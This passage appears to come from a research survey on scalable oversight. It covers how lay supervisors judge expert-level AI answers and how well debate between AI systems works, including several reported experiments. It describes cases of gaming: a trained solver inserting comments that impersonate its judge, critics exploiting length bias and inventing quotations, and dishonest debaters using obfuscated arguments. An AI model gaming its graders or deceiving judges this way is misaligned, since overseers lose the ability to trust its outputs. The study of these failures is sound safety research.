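Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study couldn't search the web. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, was the first clear measure of how far a good search engine closes the gap between experts and non-experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results. Specialists wrote 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer by searching. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field, with unrestricted web access, spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%.

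GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, which put it between the two groups, as sandwiching requires. Models now score far above that range. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, the best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is 95.45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among its legacy tests. The 95.45% isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, which is for the full test, because Diamond includes only questions that both experts who checked them got right.

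In 2023, a layperson with a question like these would have been unwise to rely on GPT-4's answer. Now, a layperson who overrules a leading model after half an hour of searching will usually be wrong. Researchers can also no longer run a sandwiching experiment on such questions by having experts score the model's answers, because the experts would make mistakes that the model doesn't.

Searching can even strengthen belief in a wrong answer. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

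Neither group beat the model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may trust its conclusion more.

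Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers, though two others did very badly. The group is too small to show that supervisors should research a question before they see the model's answer, but the idea is worth testing properly.

### Critiques and evidence from a second AI

Another approach is to have an AI model point out flaws for the supervisor to check. Elasky and colleagues summarise the two best-known studies of this approach. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in computer code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), but the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques, but that their own texts were harder to criticise. According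 to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, the model McAleese and colleagues studied, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, got a better result by dividing the work between people and an AI. Raters recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences and stated its confidence. The researchers accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 to people.

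| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, majority of people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People improved on the AI here because they were more accurate than it was on the sentences it was unsure about. Their accuracy also depended on how much of the AI's work they saw. Search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and didn't lower it on those the AI had got wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns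 of this effect, in which a supervisor may always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation.

In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Apparently, help that suits beginners can reduce the accuracy of more experienced supervisors.

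The model writing the critique also has to be better than the supervisor at finding errors. Elasky and colleagues tested this with AI judges. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more right ones. A single critique gave most of this benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

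In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and gave no benefit. The judges also did much less checking of their own when a critic was involved. They tended to report that the critic disagreed when they should have checked whether it was right.

### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, people can now verify an answer they don't understand. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run it, even on a proof that no human could follow. They have to trust the checker, but not the person or machine that wrote the proof.

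The checker confirms only the statement written in the formal language, so that statement has to match the claim people care about. Suppose an AI model wrote a formal proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Checking that proof wouldn't settle whether this can happen without an outside force. Someone who couldn't read the formal statement would have to ask a mathematician which of the two claims it expresses. Answering that would be far easier than following the proof.

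A proof checker also solves the grader's problem, because it accepts every valid formal proof and rejects every invalid one. Being right is therefore worth 100 points of approval, compared with 16.6 from the lay graders in the example, and good writing adds nothing. This may be one reason why, as Elasky and colleagues note, models rival the best humans on work that programs can check but lag on other work. If a model writes the formal statement itself, it could still earn approval by proving something easier than people wanted.

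Medicine, law and finance have no equivalent, because their conclusions depend on facts and judgements that formal rules can't supply. A program could confirm that a tooth needs a filling if it were given the depth of the decay and a rule that decay that deep needs filling. But someone still has to measure the decay, and dentists may disagree about the rule. Courts have to decide what counts as reasonable notice, and nobody can prove what a fund will earn next year.

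Programs can check small parts of such advice, including the interest on a loan, the number of years between two dates and, as in the Default Assistant, whether a quotation appears in the court file.

### From lay clients to paid supervisors

Supervisors have several advantages over clients. They can practise, as Jain and colleagues' raters did, and they can decide by majority vote, which a patient choosing a treatment can hardly do. A company can also measure how often its model is wrong, send supervisors only the doubtful answers and decide what help to show them. The exact acceptance rates from experiments on laypeople therefore probably don't apply to a well-run team of graders.

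The tendency to defer probably carries over. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had weeks to work, and some could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they still grew more confident in wrong answers. Training in the subject doesn't remove the problem either, since physicians using the medical assistant CORA often gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. Law students using the Default Assistant did better, but lawyers had already divided their task into narrow questions the students could check against the file.

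Experts may also avoid deferring to the AI by redoing all the work themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), subject experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This is a good way to catch errors, but it saves no time and is impossible once the AI can do work that its supervisors can't. Some participants suggested checking only the cases where the AI seemed most likely to be wrong, such as tests with full marks or none, which is closer to what Jain and colleagues did.

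Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers, but AI agents now write large amounts of code and run experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to such large volumes of AI work.

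Experiments may also overstate how well supervisors would do in training. In most experiments, the model's answers stay the same whatever the participants approve. In training, each approval changes the model, so if graders regularly miss a certain kind of error, the model can learn to make it more often. A team that catches 80% of a model's errors in a trial may therefore catch a smaller share after the model has trained on the team's verdicts for months. To find out, developers would have to keep testing their graders on new wrong answers from the latest version of the model, and have experts or automatic checks confirm which answers were wrong.

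## Debates between AI systems judged by non-experts

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. The judge's verdict decides which debater is rewarded, so either can gain by pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed. This would help graders who keep missing the same kind of error.

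The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth convincingly, because a good opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether it holds for real judges.

### One exchange about a debt

A judge with no legal training might have to decide whether a company sued a debtor within four years of the last payment. One AI argues that it sued too late, because the last payment was in March 2020 and the company sued in June 2025. The other replies that page 31 of the court file shows a $50 credit in August 2022, so the lawsuit was in time. The first answers that the credit was a late fee refunded by the lender, not a payment by the debtor. The judge can now settle the point by reading one line of the file, unless the second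 AI finds another payment.

A single adviser arguing the company's side could have shown the judge the credit and stopped there, and the judge might have been confident but wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until one side has nothing left to add that it expects to change the judge's mind.

Debate can also reduce a large question to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 payments add up to a certain total, and gives a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The opponent names that half, the first AI splits it again, and after ten rounds the judge has a single payment to look up. A dispute over $n$ items takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. With similar arguments, Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to short calculations could settle any question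 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. That result assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power.

### When neither side can find the false step

The halving method works only if the opponent can identify which half is wrong. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest AI can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. To identify which one, it would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. If it challenges a claim at random, that claim will almost certainly be true.

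In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that there is a mistake, but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally when people debated physics questions in experiments by Barnes in 2020. A doctor could face the same problem with a 40-step argument for an operation, knowing from experience that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is wrong.

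*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes that debaters write out arguments in which a person could check every step. The opponent points to a bad step, and people check only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. A person supervising an AI that drafts contracts, for example, would read a few sentences of each contract. Under these rules, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But an AI that learned to recognise tumours from a million scans may have no such argument to write down.

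In the 2025 paper, two AIs debate without writing out the whole argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one claim to examine further and earns a reward only if it shows that the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose a false argument has 20 steps, one of them wrong, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 95% chance of being true. The step the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only five points and the prover earns very little.

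The disadvantage is that some true arguments lose as well. An honest prover needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. If each supporting claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the argument must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. There $\rho$ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study casts at most a 4% doubt on what the majority found. A legal defence that needs 20 separate facts to be true has a $\rho$ of 20, and the same 1% doubts could add up to 20%. The method is designed to reject a fragile argument even if it is correct, because it can't tell it from a false one. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

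All these results assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors. How often real judges make such errors is an empirical question.

### Why a hidden text helps

In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple image classifier, not a human. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture the judge couldn't see. They took turns revealing pixels, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. That program could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

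Later experiments used long stories instead of a picture, with people as judges. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about the stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and the judge could join the discussion. Judges did better than with consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help human judges, who reached 88% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, as expected under Irving's assumption.

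Much of the benefit of these debates comes from quotation. If software confirms that a passage is in the story, the judge can rely on it without trusting the debater who chose it. A single adviser arguing for a wrong answer can also quote accurately, but will leave out the passage that shows the answer is wrong. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage.

Debate doesn't help much when the judge can already see all the information. A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges needed better reasoning more than missing facts. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had a smaller advantage on these problems over consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. Carro and colleagues add that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues also note that consultancy can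 be an artificially weak comparison, because the adviser has to defend answers it would not have given. Patients usually lack both the facts and the skill to reason about them, so the story experiments probably overstate how much debate would help patients.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, with the help of either a debate or a single adviser. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with research sources to cite, and participants could question it over three rounds. Each method produced 448 judgements.

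Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of the people with mainstream views who had started with that answer kept it.

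The study's counts also show how often judges sided with an AI that was right and with one that was wrong:

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with an AI that was right | 84% | 70% |
| Sided with an AI that was wrong | 63% | 30% |
| Advantage of being right | 21 points | 40 points |

An AI trained on these verdicts would gain about twice as much from being right under debate as under consultancy. For someone who just wants good advice, the comparison is different. If a share $a$ of a single adviser's answers are right, and people respond to it as they did here, their accuracy is

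$$0.84\,a + 0.37\,(1-a),$$

which exceeds the 70% from debate once $a$ is above about 70%. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, people would be right 82% of the time. Two-sided explanations from one model have the same drawback. Debate is therefore more useful for supervising an AI that might mislead people than for getting everyday advice from a good chatbot.

Debate also improved calibration, but only to a modest level. The judges' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. No group read the sources without any argument, so some of the improvement may have come simply from seeing the evidence.

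### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger test of whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it supported research into them and then gave up.

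Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the people in the debates held the mistaken general belief. Participants then chose one statement from a pair, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy group, they questioned a single copy instead. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The five human experiments produced 507 judgements, of which 172 belong to the main comparison:

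| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, because with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

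The ways people changed their minds are much better evidence for debate. People who read a debate moved towards the truth almost five times as often as they moved away from it. Those with a single adviser changed their minds more often, but about equally in both directions, and they ended up more confident but no more accurate.

Debate only partly overcame mistaken beliefs. Among people whose general belief was correct, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those whose general belief was mistaken, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so 25 of the 45 still chose the false statement. The study deliberately mixed these two groups, and overall accuracy after debate, 57.6%, would probably be higher in a group with fewer misconceptions. Some questions were easy to settle online. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which anyone could confirm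 in a minute. No group had a search engine, so the study can't show whether debate is better than searching.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions that the debaters didn't discuss. The evidence is weak, since accuracy on those questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

Stated confidence was somewhat more useful. In a larger pool of judgements made after debates, those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. They made up only 28% of the pool, so a supervisor who accepted only those judgements would have to send most cases to an expert.

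### Panels of judges

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 judgements into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. Accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the human experiments. The weighting made little difference after the debates, raising the number of correct groups from 45 to 47.

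The researchers formed these groups afterwards from answers they already had, so nobody actually served on a voting panel. The improvement is still plausible, because voting amplifies whatever most judges think. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 44% of the time, like the people with mistaken beliefs after a debate, the majority is right only 42% of the time. The debate results fit this pattern. With weighted voting, groups in which most members began with a correct general belief were right 86.1% of the time after the debates, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most began with a mistaken one. A company choosing a panel would need to avoid people who share a misconception, which is hard if it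 doesn't know the answer itself.

In another experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading the debates and 78.9% afterwards, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2019 argument by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, and Gemma may have been below it.

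Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by the false side. To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the models to change their view if the reasons were strong enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too sweeping.

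AI judges on panels tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that was the only one with the right answer switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, and a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer switched 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned personas, where lone dissenters abandoned a right answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time.

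Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in some combinations of models. In one of these, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while the debaters' model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. Debate improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 14 points out of 100 compared with consultancy. Solving the puzzles means finding a pattern in coloured grids, so when the critic claimed that a solution broke the pattern, the judge could check the claim against the grids. Carro's judges had nothing on the screen that they could use to check a claim about Concorde.

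### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters were not trained on the judges' verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded for each verdict against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

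Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the right answers. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

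The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge without such restrictions. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Software that checks quotations would have caught the invented ones, but not a false claim about the mathematics.

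Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with access to the right answers. These critics learned to recognise whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. This casts some doubt on Irving's assumption, because refuting a lie only works if the judge accepts the refutation. The study had no human judges, and mathematics gives a judge more to check than most professional advice does.

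### What the judge still can't check

When two AI systems debate, each has a reason to tell the lay judge what the other left out, whereas a single adviser has no opponent to do this. But the opponent has to know about the omission, and two copies of the same model probably share many false beliefs.

The experiments with assigned answers also always give one side the right answer. When one AI argues for surgery and another for physiotherapy, both may be wrong, because the patient's best choice may be to wait. In Irving's original version, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a bad option. But they may choose the same answer, and then the patient hears no opposing case and must again trust the AI.

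Even a perfect debate only narrows the disagreement to a point that someone has to check. In the debt case, that point is a line on page 31, which the judge can read. In a debate about an irregular heartbeat, the point might be whether one spike on a recording came too early. The patient would know what the two sides disagreed about but would still need a cardiologist to settle it.
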